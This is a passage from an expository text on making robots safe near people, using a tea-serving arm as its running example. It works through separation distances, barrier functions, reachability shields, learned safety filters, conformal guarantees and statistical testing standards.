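How far a rule generalises depends on how well it captures the cause. The cabinet rule is broad, because the swept area matters equally if the obstacle is a wall or a wheelchair. It could also protect a person's foot, provided the foot stays still and the robot detects it. The bucket rule is much narrower, because the problem was the load on the wrist, and standing up won't help if the robot then holds a heavy tray at arm's length. The rule about natural postures might be harmful if an unusual posture were the only way to keep a hot mug clear of someone's lap.

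The agent can also write the wrong rule, because the cause of a mishap is rarely clear from the mishap alone. If the tea arm spilled tea on someone who had reached out early, it might adopt the rule "move more slowly", which could give the next person even more time to reach out early.

People and software both check the agent's work, but neither check is designed to test whether a rule is right. The operator supplied the correction about standing up. On real robots, a program enters the shared library only after it has worked without supervision and the software has validated the evidence. This shows that the program can complete its task, but not that a safety rule inside it prevents the accident, because a successful run may never come close to one. A better check would safely recreate the original situation, for example with a foam cabinet or a mug of cold water, and compare the robot's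 behaviour with and without the rule.

Huang and colleagues also prevent the agent from changing the most important safeguards. Separate software checks each movement against limits on the workspace, the joints and collisions between parts of the robot, and an operator can halt the robot at any time. This separation seems essential near people, because an agent that writes its own rules after mishaps can write bad ones.

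### Preserving people's options instead of following rules

Salge's proposal to preserve people's empowerment, introduced earlier with the robot that shoves someone away from a falling object, would avoid the need to foresee every case in a rule. Researchers often measure empowerment in bits. In the simplest case, where every action has a certain result, it is

log₂ N

where N is the number of different situations a person can bring about within a set number of steps. Suppose a seated person can drink the tea, put it down, pick up a phone or stand up. N is 4, so their empowerment is 2 bits. If the robot leaves its arm across the chair so that they can't stand, N falls to 3 and their empowerment to about 1.6 bits. A badly scalded hand might leave only two options, or 1 bit.

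Unlike a rule against injury, this measure penalizes excessive protection. A robot that only had to prevent scalds could refuse to serve hot tea. Salge gives the more extreme example of the film *I, Robot*, in which robots confine people to keep them safe. Confinement would sharply reduce people's empowerment, so a robot designed to preserve empowerment would have a reason not to lock anyone in.

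The measure can also miss an injury. A small scald hurts, but if the person can still do everything they could before, N stays at 4 and the robot registers no loss. In Salge's proposal, the robot also has to protect its own empowerment, for instance by keeping enough power and avoiding damage. That could conflict with a person's safety, just as a pain signal that protects the robot can.

Designers who use empowerment would still need injury records. Salge argues that robots typically need only a model of how the world works, without special programming for each situation. But the tea arm's model has to predict that hot tea burns skin and that a four-year-old may tip the mug, and hospital records contain facts of this kind. Empowerment therefore seems more useful for choosing between actions that already meet fixed limits on force and temperature than for replacing those limits.

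## Safety limits that do not depend on having seen harm

Engineers can calculate some safety limits before a robot has hurt anyone. If they know how quickly an arm can brake and how fast a person can move, they can work out how far apart the two must stay for the arm to stop in time. By contrast, a robot that learns only by trial and error may have to try a destructive action before it learns to avoid that action, as Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues note in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (2023).

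Calculated limits depend on assumptions rather than examples of harm. The model of the robot, including its brakes, has to be accurate. The sensors have to locate the person to within a known error, and the person must not move faster than the engineers assumed. If an assumption is false, the limit may not protect the person, and the calculation will not reveal the mistake.

### Leaving room to stop

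*Speed and separation monitoring* keeps a moving robot far enough away that it can stop before a person reaches it. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, which ISO partly absorbed into its 2025 standard for industrial robots, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the required distance as

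S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes. S_r is how far the robot moves while reacting, and S_s is its braking distance. C is how far a hand can enter the monitored area before the sensors detect it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the tea arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds. The person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption when the system doesn't measure their speed. Allow 0.1 metres for C and the Z terms together.

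| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's movement while reacting | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.5 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.075 |
| Sensing error and reach | | 0.1 |
| Total | | about 0.87 |

The person's movement accounts for about three quarters of the total distance. Halving the arm's speed reduces the total to about 0.54 metres, mainly because the arm stops sooner and the person has less time to approach.

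*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves the same relation for the robot's speed, so that a controller can slow the arm gradually instead of stopping it at a fixed line. In this example, the arm may move at 0.21 metres per second when the person is half a metre away and must be stationary at 0.26 metres. A seated person could then take the mug of tea from the gripper, but the robot could not serve someone who can't reach that far.

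Faster sensing shortens the distance a robot must keep from a person. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a distance of 0.236 metres for an arm moving at 5 metres per second with a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, excluding the terms for the person's position and reach. That figure allows only 5 centimetres for braking. An arm that brakes steadily from that speed in a tenth of a second, the time the paper states, needs 25 centimetres, which would raise the total to about 0.44 metres.

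The safe distance also depends on how fast the person is assumed to move. Two papers on robot arms cite the same standard, ISO 13855, but one uses a speed of 1.6 metres per second and the other uses 2. At the higher speed, the tea arm has to stay 1.03 metres away instead of 0.87. A startled person's hand might move faster than either speed.

### A speed limit that tightens with distance

A *control barrier function* is a formula that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. Zhang and colleagues describe how a filter uses this function to keep the robot within that region while changing the policy's commands as little as possible.

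For the tea arm, let d be the distance to the person and 0.2 metres the smallest safe distance. The barrier function is

h = d − 0.2

The filter allows h to shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

dh/dt ≥ −2h

The 2 is a rate per second that the designer chooses. If the person is still and the arm approaches at speed v, then dh/dt is −v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ 2(d − 0.2)

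At 0.5 metres, the arm may approach at up to 0.6 metres per second. If the policy commands 0.9, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.6 and does not change sideways movement. At 0.3 metres the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.2 metres it is zero. An arm that always moves at the limit keeps getting closer to the 0.2-metre boundary but never crosses it.

The chosen rate also affects how far the tea climbs the wall of the mug. An arm following this limit from 0.6 metres per second must at first slow at 1.2 metres per second squared, which makes the tea climb about 5 millimetres by the formula given earlier. A rate of 1 per second would halve the permitted speed and quarter the deceleration.

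If the person moves towards the arm at speed w, the limit becomes v ≤ 2(d − 0.2) − w. When the person is half a metre away and approaching at 1.6 metres per second, this gives v ≤ −1, so the arm must retreat at 1 metre per second or faster. If the arm can't do this, no command meets the condition. The designer therefore has to make the arm slow down earlier, using a barrier function that accounts for how fast people can move and how quickly the arm can accelerate.

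Zhang and colleagues write that a single barrier function often stops being valid when contact begins or changes. The designer may need a separate function for each kind of contact, and a way to detect which one applies. A barrier based on distance may therefore work well until the person takes hold of the mug, then become useless.

### Checking a way out before every movement

*Reachability analysis* calculates every position that the robot and the person could occupy over a period of time. If a person's hand can move at 1.6 metres per second, the region it could occupy grows by 16 centimetres in every direction each tenth of a second. If the person's region and the robot's never overlap, the person and the robot can't collide, whatever the person does.

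Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, used this to protect people from a robot arm that is still learning. Their *shield* sits between the policy and the motors and works as follows:

1. Five times a second, the policy proposes a target position for the joints.
2. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield plans a short movement towards the target, followed by a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a complete stop.
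3. It checks whether the person could reach any part of the arm before the arm has stopped.
4. If not, the arm makes the short movement. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and begins each movement only with a verified way to stop. By induction, it stays safe for as long as it runs. The proof does not depend on the policy, so it holds even when the policy is untrained and its actions are random.

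Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a recording of a real person walking up to a table and turning a wrench. In one task, the arm had to reach random positions. Without the shield, it hit the person while moving in about 20 per cent of attempts, or roughly 1,200 times over a training run of 6,000 attempts. With the shield, it never hit the person while moving. Both policies ended with a success rate of about 65 per cent, although the one without the shield learned slightly faster.

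In the other task, the person stood in the arm's most direct path. The unprotected policy hit them in almost every attempt during the first half of training and in about 25 per cent during the second half, and it never learned to reach the goal. The protected policy learned to go around them. The shield probably helped it learn because a collision ended the attempt, so the unprotected policy rarely got far enough to discover the longer path. Adding a large penalty for collisions didn't improve the unprotected policy.

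The simulated person followed a recording and never reacted to the arm. This matters less than it would for a learned safety method, because the guarantee covers any movement below 2 metres per second. A more important limitation is that about 10 per cent of the protected attempts in the random task ended with the person walking into the stationary arm. The researchers count this as safe, which is reasonable for a bare arm but less so for one holding hot tea.

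### Allowing contact that does no harm

A ban on contact rules out much of a care robot's work. To help someone into a jacket, the robot has to draw the sleeve along their arm with its gripper a few centimetres from the skin. Under the separation rule above, it would have to stop 26 centimetres away. Washing someone or lifting them out of bed involves contact throughout.

*Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, MIT, 2021) describes a planner that accepts a movement if it avoids a collision or if any collision would be harmless. The planner allows for uncertainty about how the person will move, and its safety guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. The researchers tested it in simulation and on a real robot that helped with dressing, and found that accepting harmless impacts led to more efficient plans.

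The spring model for force limits can let a robot move where the separation rule would keep it still. For a forearm resting on an armrest and a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the clamping limit allows a speed of about 0.25 metres per second. But the calculation covers only direct contact, and a robot can also hurt someone by pulling on a sleeve that has caught on their elbow.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* extends the shield described above to allow harmless contact. For each planned movement, the shield checks whether the arm could touch the person and whether it could trap them against furniture or between two of its own parts. It then limits the arm's energy according to the body part, the shape of the tool and the type of contact.

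To compare safety methods, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks at a table while the robot stood still. They then simulated how much of its planned movement the robot would have completed under each method.

| Method | Movement completed (%) | Guaranteed under the paper's assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8 | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5 | No |
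| Stop only when a collision would otherwise be possible | 59.2 | Yes |
| Allow contact, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3 | Yes |
| Allow contact and distinguish clamping from free contact | 92.6 | Yes |

The most cautious and most permissive methods both guarantee safety, so most of the lost movement in the top row came from a crude model rather than from the guarantee itself. The fixed limit of 0.25 metres per second does not guarantee safety because a sharp tool can injure someone at that speed. On a real arm, the full method completed 93.7 per cent of the movement. In a separate test, the researchers clamped a force sensor with four tool shapes, using settings for five body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit.

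To allow the extra movement, the shield needs a map of everything that could trap someone, which is easier to provide for a factory table than for an armchair that people move around. It also relies on the person not adding to the impact by moving into the arm. If the arm moves at 0.3 metres per second and the person leans into it at 1 metre per second, the collision has about 19 times the energy it would have if the person were still.

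Unless a safety limit prevents contact altogether, it depends on data about injuries, though robots need not have caused them. The energy limits for blunt contact come from ISO. The limits for sharp tools come from experiments on skin, and the researchers assume that human skin behaves like the skin of a dewclaw, the small raised claw on some animals' legs.

### When no strategy guarantees success

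A robot can obey every safety limit and still have no sure way to finish its task. For example, if a person keeps moving their hand away, the robot can't guarantee that it will hand them an object. Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian of the University of Colorado Boulder study such cases in *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2025), treating the task as a game against another player whose moves the robot can't control.

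A *winning* strategy succeeds whatever the other player does. Where none exists, the proposed alternative is an *admissible* strategy, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well against every behaviour and better against some. Suppose the arm can hold the mug out at once, or wave it about first and then hold it out. If waving never speeds up the handover and sometimes delays it, waving is not admissible.

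The researchers prove that admissible strategies always exist, but find that they can be too optimistic. An arm might keep following the person's hand because the handover would be quick if they cooperated, even when putting the mug on the table would be more reliable. The researchers therefore propose a stricter kind of strategy that also secures the best result the robot can guarantee. This is a sensible way to choose between safe actions but would be a poor way to decide which actions are safe, because an admissible strategy can still do badly against some behaviour, and a person who moves unexpectedly should not be scalded.

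### Learning what to avoid, then calculating how

The methods described so far need a formula for the danger. A formula for distance is easy to write, but one for spilling is much harder. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses labelled images to train a model of what counts as a failure, then applies a form of reachability analysis to that model.

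Their starting point is a value V for each state s:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)}

Here ℓ is negative if the robot has already failed, and s′ is the state that follows an action. The robot picks the action that leads to the highest V, and the minimum makes V reflect the worst moment along the way. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. A safety critic, by contrast, estimates the probability of failure.

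In a *latent safety filter*, s is a *latent state*, the list of numbers into which a world model compresses the camera images. A classifier trained on labelled images computes ℓ. The program then learns V and the safest action in each state by practising inside the world model, so it causes no further spills. While the robot works, the filter replaces the policy's action with the safest one if V falls below a threshold.

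The researchers tested the filter on a real arm that lifted an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. They then applied the filter to a policy they had deliberately trained to lift the bag by the wrong end. The number of runs with spills dropped from 11 of 15 to 4, and three of those four spilled only a single sweet. With so few runs, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the filter clearly made large spills rarer.

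A simulation experiment compared the filter with a safety critic like the one in SQRL, built on the same world model. The robot had to pick up a block from between two others without knocking either over, and each method had 50 attempts.

| Method | Block lifted safely (%) | Neighbour knocked over (%) | Block not lifted, nothing knocked over (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with a penalty, no filter | 64 | 36 | 0 |
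| Safety critic, risk threshold 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| Safety critic, risk threshold 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Latent safety filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The filter did best on both safety and the task. It beat the stricter critic at preventing falls by only one attempt in 50, but the two differed more clearly on the task, because tightening the critic's threshold almost stopped the robot from working.

A filter of this kind still needs examples of failure, because it can prevent only outcomes that its world model can predict. However, spilling a few hundred sweets to provide those examples does far less harm than scalding someone. Like other learned methods, the filter can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. It worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth, but it didn't prevent spills from M&M bags, which are stiffer. The researchers think that the M&M bags looked similar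 enough in the images but moved differently. A tea robot trained with a heavy mug might have the same problem with a paper cup.

Heat is a particular problem because an ordinary camera can't detect it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a simulated vehicle that overheats in a hot area but looks burnt in colour images only after it leaves. The simulation tests whether a filter learns to avoid overheating or only to avoid images that show the damage. If a robot spilled hot tea on someone, its camera might show reddened skin only after the scald. A temperature sensor on the gripper would probably help more than additional images.

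### Which guarantees survive

Exact reachability analysis with a correct model proves that the robot can stay safe from every state in which V is positive. But Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the latent version has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the learned V can all be wrong. Even a perfect solution would guarantee only that the robot does its best to avoid what its world model represents as failure.

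Conformal calibration gives a weaker, statistical guarantee. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses it to set the filter's threshold from recorded unsafe actions that were not used in training. The filter then accepts a new unsafe action with a probability of at most δ, which the designer chooses. The method needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded unsafe actions, which is 19 for a δ of 5 per cent and 999 for a δ of 0.1 per cent, so a strict guarantee still requires many recorded failures.

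The bound also assumes that unsafe actions in use are of the same kinds as the recorded ones, and in the same proportions. A new person or a different mug can break this assumption. The robot also stays safe only if the backup movement that replaces a refused action is safe.

Calibration can make any filter meet the bound, but a bad filter does so by refusing many safe actions. Mootz and colleagues trace part of this problem to the latent state. If the world model gives a full mug and an empty one the same latent state, the filter can't distinguish them, so a filter that rarely allows a spill will also block quick movements with an empty mug. In a simulated navigation task, a separate network trained only on safety labels distinguished safe from unsafe situations better than the world model did, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions. But no network can recover information the camera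 didn't capture, such as the level of tea in an opaque mug filmed from the side.

A shield placed after all the learned parts gives the most reliable guarantee. Its proof doesn't depend on the policy, the world model or the latent filter, so errors in them can't invalidate it. However, the guarantee covers only what the shield's formulas describe, so a shield against collisions won't stop the arm from spilling tea.

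### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters of learned limits and supporters of derived limits agree more than their arguments suggest. Thumm and Althoff want robots to learn, but with a safety shield in place. Nakamura and colleagues start from a classical method for calculating safety and learn only the parts that nobody can write down. Both approaches also use data, including measurements of how fast people walk.

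They disagree about what to do when a danger is hard to put into a formula. Nakamura and colleagues argue that safety in a home means much more than avoiding collisions, and that a formula for how sweets move in a soft bag would be extremely difficult to write. A supporter of derived limits can reply that engineers should simplify the task. If a mug 8 centimetres wide is filled to a centimetre below the rim, the formula for how tea tilts gives a maximum acceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared, before allowing for waves. A lid would make even that limit less important. Simplifying the task works well when the robot carries the mug alone, but much less well when a person with shaking hands pulls on it.

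The other disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. Thumm and Althoff write that even a very low chance of collision is often unacceptable when people are involved, which is an argument against any method that only reduces the collision rate. But a proof doesn't bring the real risk to zero either, because its premises can fail. If the cameras lose track of the person's hand once in 10,000 handovers, the guarantee does not hold for that handover, and the proof does not show how often this happens.

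The case for derived limits is still stronger, because engineers can test their premises without putting anyone in danger. They can measure the arm's stopping time a thousand times in an empty room or check the cameras with a dummy hand, but they can't safely run repeated trials to measure how often a robot scalds people. But none of these studies compares a derived shield with a learned filter on the same task beside a real person, so the evidence doesn't show how many injuries either would prevent.

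Whether the learned filter can override the derived limits therefore matters more than choosing between them. If the filter can only make the tea arm slower or more cautious than the limits require, its mistakes delay the task and perhaps waste some tea. But if it can also relax the limits, for example because it has classified the person as slow-moving, the safety guarantee depends on that classification being right.

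## Testing a robot before it works near people

A calculated safety limit protects someone only if the arm brakes as fast as the engineers assumed and the cameras locate the person's hand. Engineers check this with two kinds of testing. *Verification* tests whether the robot meets its specification, and *validation* tests whether a robot built to that specification keeps people safe in use.

Suppose the specification requires the tea arm to stop within 0.3 seconds and keep the mug within 10 degrees of level. Engineers can verify both with a high-speed camera. But if people tend to grab the mug by its rim and tip it, an arm that meets the specification may still scald them. Kim and colleagues also warn that a high success rate is not direct evidence of safety.

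### From hazard analysis to the first users

Testing normally goes in stages from analysis on paper to trials with people, so that a robot has passed the cheaper and safer tests before anyone sits next to it.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Which dangers the design must deal with | Dangers nobody thought of |
| Simulation | How the policy behaves in many thousands of situations | Effects that the simulator gets wrong |
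| Force-measuring devices and dummies | Force and pressure at chosen points and speeds | Flinches, fear and sudden grabs |
| Supervised trials with volunteers | How real people react | Rare injuries, or injuries to people unlike the volunteers |
| Limited deployment | Uses and surroundings that nobody planned for | Rare injuries, until the robots have worked for a very long time |

DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, describes a hazard analysis in which engineers first define the machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse. They then list the hazards in every phase of its life, starting with the machine as it would be without any protection. The list must cover cleaning, fault-finding and maintenance, when many of the factory accidents described earlier happened. Engineers must also check that a protective measure creates no new hazard, and consider what could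 happen if an industrial machine ends up outside industry, such as a factory arm serving tea in a living room.

The analysis leads to a written specification for each safety function. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide to the main standard for machine controls, the specification must state what triggers the function, how the machine must react and how quickly, and how it must behave when power fails. It must also set priorities between safety functions that could conflict. For the tea arm, the engineers would have to decide in advance whether freeing a trapped hand matters more than keeping the mug level. DGUV recommends that people from outside the project check the specification, since they are more likely to notice what the designers took for granted.

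Volunteer trials come much later, and testers can make them fairly safe by using lukewarm water and having an operator hold a stop button. But small trials prove less than the number of handovers suggests. If 15 volunteers each receive 20 mugs without incident, all 300 successful handovers come from the same 15 people. The result is still compatible with the robot being unsafe for up to 18 per cent of people like them. If all 15 are healthy adults, the trial provides very little evidence that the robot is safe for a frail 85-year-old.

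### Measuring contact

To check a robot against the force limits, testers let it hit or squeeze a measuring device. The device typically contains a force sensor, a spring as stiff as the body part it represents, and a rubber layer in place of skin. A pressure-sensitive film on top records the highest local pressure. To test for a hand trapped on the armrest, the testers would fix the device to the armrest, fit a spring of 75 newtons per millimetre, and bring the robot's arm down at its highest permitted speed. The measured force should stay within the clamping limit of 140 newtons.

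They need both measurements, because the rim of a mug could pass the force test and fail the pressure test.

If a robot repeats one programmed path, testers can measure contact at every place where it might touch someone. A robot running a learned policy may take a slightly different path each time, so testers can't measure them all. They need a separate safety function that caps the arm's speed, whatever the policy commands. They can then measure contact at that speed for the worst postures and contact points.

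The device doesn't measure scalds. Testers could seat a dummy in the chair, give the arm a mug of cold water, and weigh the dummy's wet clothes after a spill. This would show how much tea might land on someone, but to estimate the burn, testers would also need the tea's temperature and data on how heat damages skin.

### Where simulation misleads

A simulator can run thousands of handovers overnight without any real spills, but the results are only as good as its model of contact. In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an arm in simulation to fit a wrench onto a nut, and trained a failure predictor on 10,000 simulated attempts. They write that friction and the bending of objects differ greatly between the simulator and the real world. On the real arm, the wrench sometimes stuck to the nut or turned it out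 of line.

The designers tried to make the simulation harder than reality by adding errors of up to 2 millimetres and 10 degrees to the measured positions. This is a sensible precaution against errors they know about, but it does not help with effects missing from the simulator, such as a sleeve catching on the gripper. The real arm also used a different controller, with force feedback to prevent strong contacts, so the simulated attempts did not test the complete system.

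Simulated people can mislead even more because many of them, like the recorded person in the shield tests described earlier, never react to the robot. A policy may learn to rely on this. If the simulated person always holds still until the mug arrives, the arm can look safe while approaching at a speed that would make a real person jerk back.

Kim and colleagues write that future research needs, among other things, evidence that carries over from simulation to reality. Until there is more of it, a failure in simulation is a good reason to investigate, but many simulated successes are weak evidence that people will be safe.

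### How many hours without an injury are enough

Suppose a robot works for n hours without injuring anyone. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−λn)

Setting this to 0.05 gives λn = 3.0, so

λ = 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the chance of completing all n hours without an injury would have been less than 5 per cent.

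To show that a robot injures someone less than once per million hours, its developers need three million hours of operation without an injury. A fleet of 100 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would take 7.5 years to reach that total. If one injury occurs during that time, the developers need about 4.7 million hours, or almost 12 years.

The same formula works for handovers. An arm that serves tea three times a day completes about 1,100 handovers in a year. If nobody is scalded, the upper bound on the risk is 3/1,100, or about 0.27 per cent per handover, which still allows three scalds in the following year. The same reasoning applies to any period, so a month without injuries is compatible with an average of three injuries a month.

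The formula may also underestimate the risk. Injuries are not independent if one faulty batch of sensors affects the whole fleet, and the rate is not constant if the robots move from healthy office workers to hospital patients. Three million hours with the office workers would provide little evidence about the risk to the patients.

### The failure rate of a protective stop

Engineers already require a protective stop to have a very low failure rate, and they can't wait decades to measure it. The machine-control standard grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. IFA (2017) gives the range of dangerous failure rates permitted at each level, and the last column of the table shows how long the fleet of 100 robots would need to run without a failure to confirm the upper end of each range.

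| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Time for 100 robots to confirm the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| b | 3 in a million to under 10 in a million | 9 months |
| c | 1 in a million to under 3 in a million | 2.5 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to under 1 in a million | 7.5 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to under 1 in 10 million | 75 years |

According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 standard for robot applications sets performance level d as the default for a protective stop and level c for an emergency stop. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot-controls maker KEBA, lists a rate of dangerous failures below 4.43 in 10 million per hour as one accepted alternative to the older requirement. Confirming that rate by observing the fleet would take about 17 years.

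Engineers calculate a safety system's failure rate from the reliability of each component, how the components are connected, how well self-tests find faults, and the chance that one cause disables two channels at once. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) provides formulas based on Markov models, which treat a system as moving between states such as working, faulty and failed. Engineers can calculate this rate because the parts are simple and their failure rates are known. IFA adds that engineers must also prevent errors in the software and the design, which the calculated rate does not cover.

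To choose the level, engineers consider how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. A scald can leave permanent damage, and a seated person can hardly escape, but three handovers a day count as infrequent because the standard's threshold is once every 15 minutes. On the standard's chart, this combination gives level d, and frequent exposure would raise it to level e.

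IFA explains that engineers may lower the required level by one step if comparable machines have caused few accidents, all of them minor. The lowered level must still be at least as high as the level of those machines, because their good record may be due to their safeguards. An arm that serves hot tea has hardly any comparable machines, so its designers should not claim this reduction.

Learned critics fall far short of these rates. A performance level is given in failures per hour, whereas a miss rate is the share of dangerous situations without a warning, so the figures must be converted before they can be compared. Suppose the policy starts a dangerous movement once every 100 hours, and the critic misses 43 per cent of them, as SEVI's did in changed surroundings. The critic would then miss one about every 230 hours. To miss only one per million hours, it could miss no more than one dangerous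 movement in 10,000. To show that it met this target, its developers would have to test it on 30,000 dangerous movements, and it would have to catch them all.

The comparison favors the protective stop in one way, because the stop's failure rate counts only faults in the safety function and excludes dangers the function was never designed to detect. For example, a stop triggered by force can work as designed while the robot spills tea into someone's lap. A critic might have detected the tilting mug, so it can be a useful addition to the stop, but not a substitute for it. The same calculation is much harder for a neural network, because its errors depend on its inputs rather than on worn-out parts. DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 standard has no specific requirements for AI.

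### Looking for rare failures without waiting for them

If one handover in 100,000 scalds someone, testers need about 300,000 random simulated handovers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a scald. They can save time by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation.

*Importance sampling* does this and then corrects for it. Suppose one person in 1,000 grabs the mug too early. The testers simulate 10,000 handovers and make half of the people grab early. If 50 of those 5,000 handovers end in a spill, the risk after an early grab is about 1 per cent. Each simulated early grab was 500 times too common, so the estimated risk in ordinary use is

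0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

An ordinary sample of 10,000 would contain about ten early grabs and probably no spill at all.

The estimate depends on how often people grab early. If one in 100 people do, the risk is ten times higher. If none of the 5,000 people in the other half of the sample, who waited, were scalded, the upper bound on their risk is 3/5,000, or 60 in 100,000. The testers have measured the risk of early grabs quite well, but they have not shown that the total risk is anywhere near 1 in 100,000.

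*Adaptive stress testing* uses a learning or search program to find failures in simulation. The program controls disturbances, such as when the person moves and how late the camera image arrives. It gains points when the robot fails and loses points for unlikely disturbances, so a failure caused by a slightly early reach and a short camera delay scores higher than one caused by a hand that suddenly jumps a metre. This gives engineers believable failures to fix. It doesn't give them an accident rate, and it can miss failures. A failure may also result from a flaw in the simulator, so engineers should recreate it with a real arm and a dummy before they change the robot.

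Testers can also build *adversarial scenes*, designed to make the robot fail. For a tea arm, these might include a glass mug, a dark tablecloth or a child's hand next to an adult's. Failures then appear much faster. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52 per cent of a small drone's flights crashed in a simulated room with obstacles left out of its flight planner. At that rate, about 48 flights produce 25 crashes. If only one flight in 10,000 crashed, it would take about 250,000 flights. But the crash rate in such a scene does not measure the rate in ordinary use, because the testers chose the scene to cause failures.

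### Limiting the share of dangers that a warning misses

Feldman and colleagues used their 25 crashes to set the threshold for a warning through *conformal prediction*. This method, which the calibrated safety filters described earlier also use, limits the share of dangers that a warning misses.

Nineteen recorded dangerous handovers are enough to limit the chance of missing the next one to 5 per cent. A model gives each recorded handover a danger score, and the developers set the alarm threshold at the lowest score. If the next dangerous handover resembles the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it ranks below all the others and escapes the alarm is therefore at most one in 20.

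In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) use 30 dangerous examples to explain why the limit seems to contradict the statistics above. Catching all 30 does not prove that a fixed warning system's miss rate is below 5 per cent, because the upper bound, calculated as before, is about 9.5 per cent. Yet conformal prediction can provide a 5 per cent limit from the same number of examples.

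The conformal limit is an average over all the sets of examples the developers might have collected, so a warning built from an unlucky set can miss more dangers than the limit. With 19 examples, there is about a 14 per cent chance that the warning misses more than one danger in ten. Someone who buys a robot can't tell whether its warning is one of these.

Luo and colleagues also note that the limit on misses applies to each danger separately, so several misses may happen together. This matters little to a driver who will probably have at most one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. Similarly, it matters less to a care home with one tea arm than to a manufacturer whose 10,000 arms might all miss the same unfamiliar type of cup. Luo and colleagues tested their method on driver warnings and robotic grasping, and report false-alarm rates below 1 per cent in many set-ups.

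Feldman and colleagues use distance instead of a danger score. A person watches recordings and stops each one when it becomes unsafe, which marks that state. The warning sounds whenever the drone comes within a set distance of a marked state. To set this distance, the program measures how far each marked state is from the nearest other one. For a miss rate of at most 20 per cent with 25 marked states, it uses the 21st smallest of these measurements. Without a warning system, 52 per cent of flights crashed, so at most about 10 per cent should become unsafe without a warning. None of the 50 test flights crashed.

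The limit does not guarantee an early warning, because it still holds if the alarm sounds only at the moment the person marked as unsafe. On the tea arm, that could be when the tea leaves the mug. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking a state several steps before the failure, which would give the arm some time to react.

Like the safety filters, the limit fails if new dangers don't resemble the recorded ones. Liu and colleagues decided against such methods for their wrench task because they had trained in simulation, and real-world physics was too different. Adversarial scenes produce dangerous examples quickly, but the limit then holds only for dangers like the ones the testers staged.

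### FAIL-Detect and learning from success alone

Collecting even 19 dangerous handovers is unpleasant, so some researchers try to detect failures without any examples of them. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, a method that learns what successful runs look like and raises an alarm when a new run departs from them.

The method has two steps. First, a network reduces what the robot observes at each moment to a single score. In the best version, the network learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce values far from the centre, so the score is the sum of their squares. Second, the program runs the robot successfully several more times and records how the score usually changes during the task. The threshold at each moment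 t is

μ_t + h_t

where μ_t is the usual score at that moment and h_t is a margin. A higher score is therefore acceptable at the moment of grasping, say, if successful runs also have high scores there.

Conformal prediction sets the margin here to limit false alarms. If the designer chooses 5 per cent, at most 5 per cent of successful runs should trigger the alarm. The method does not limit missed failures, because it uses no examples of failure. For a robot near people, limiting missed failures matters more, since a missed failure may injure someone while a false alarm usually only delays the task.

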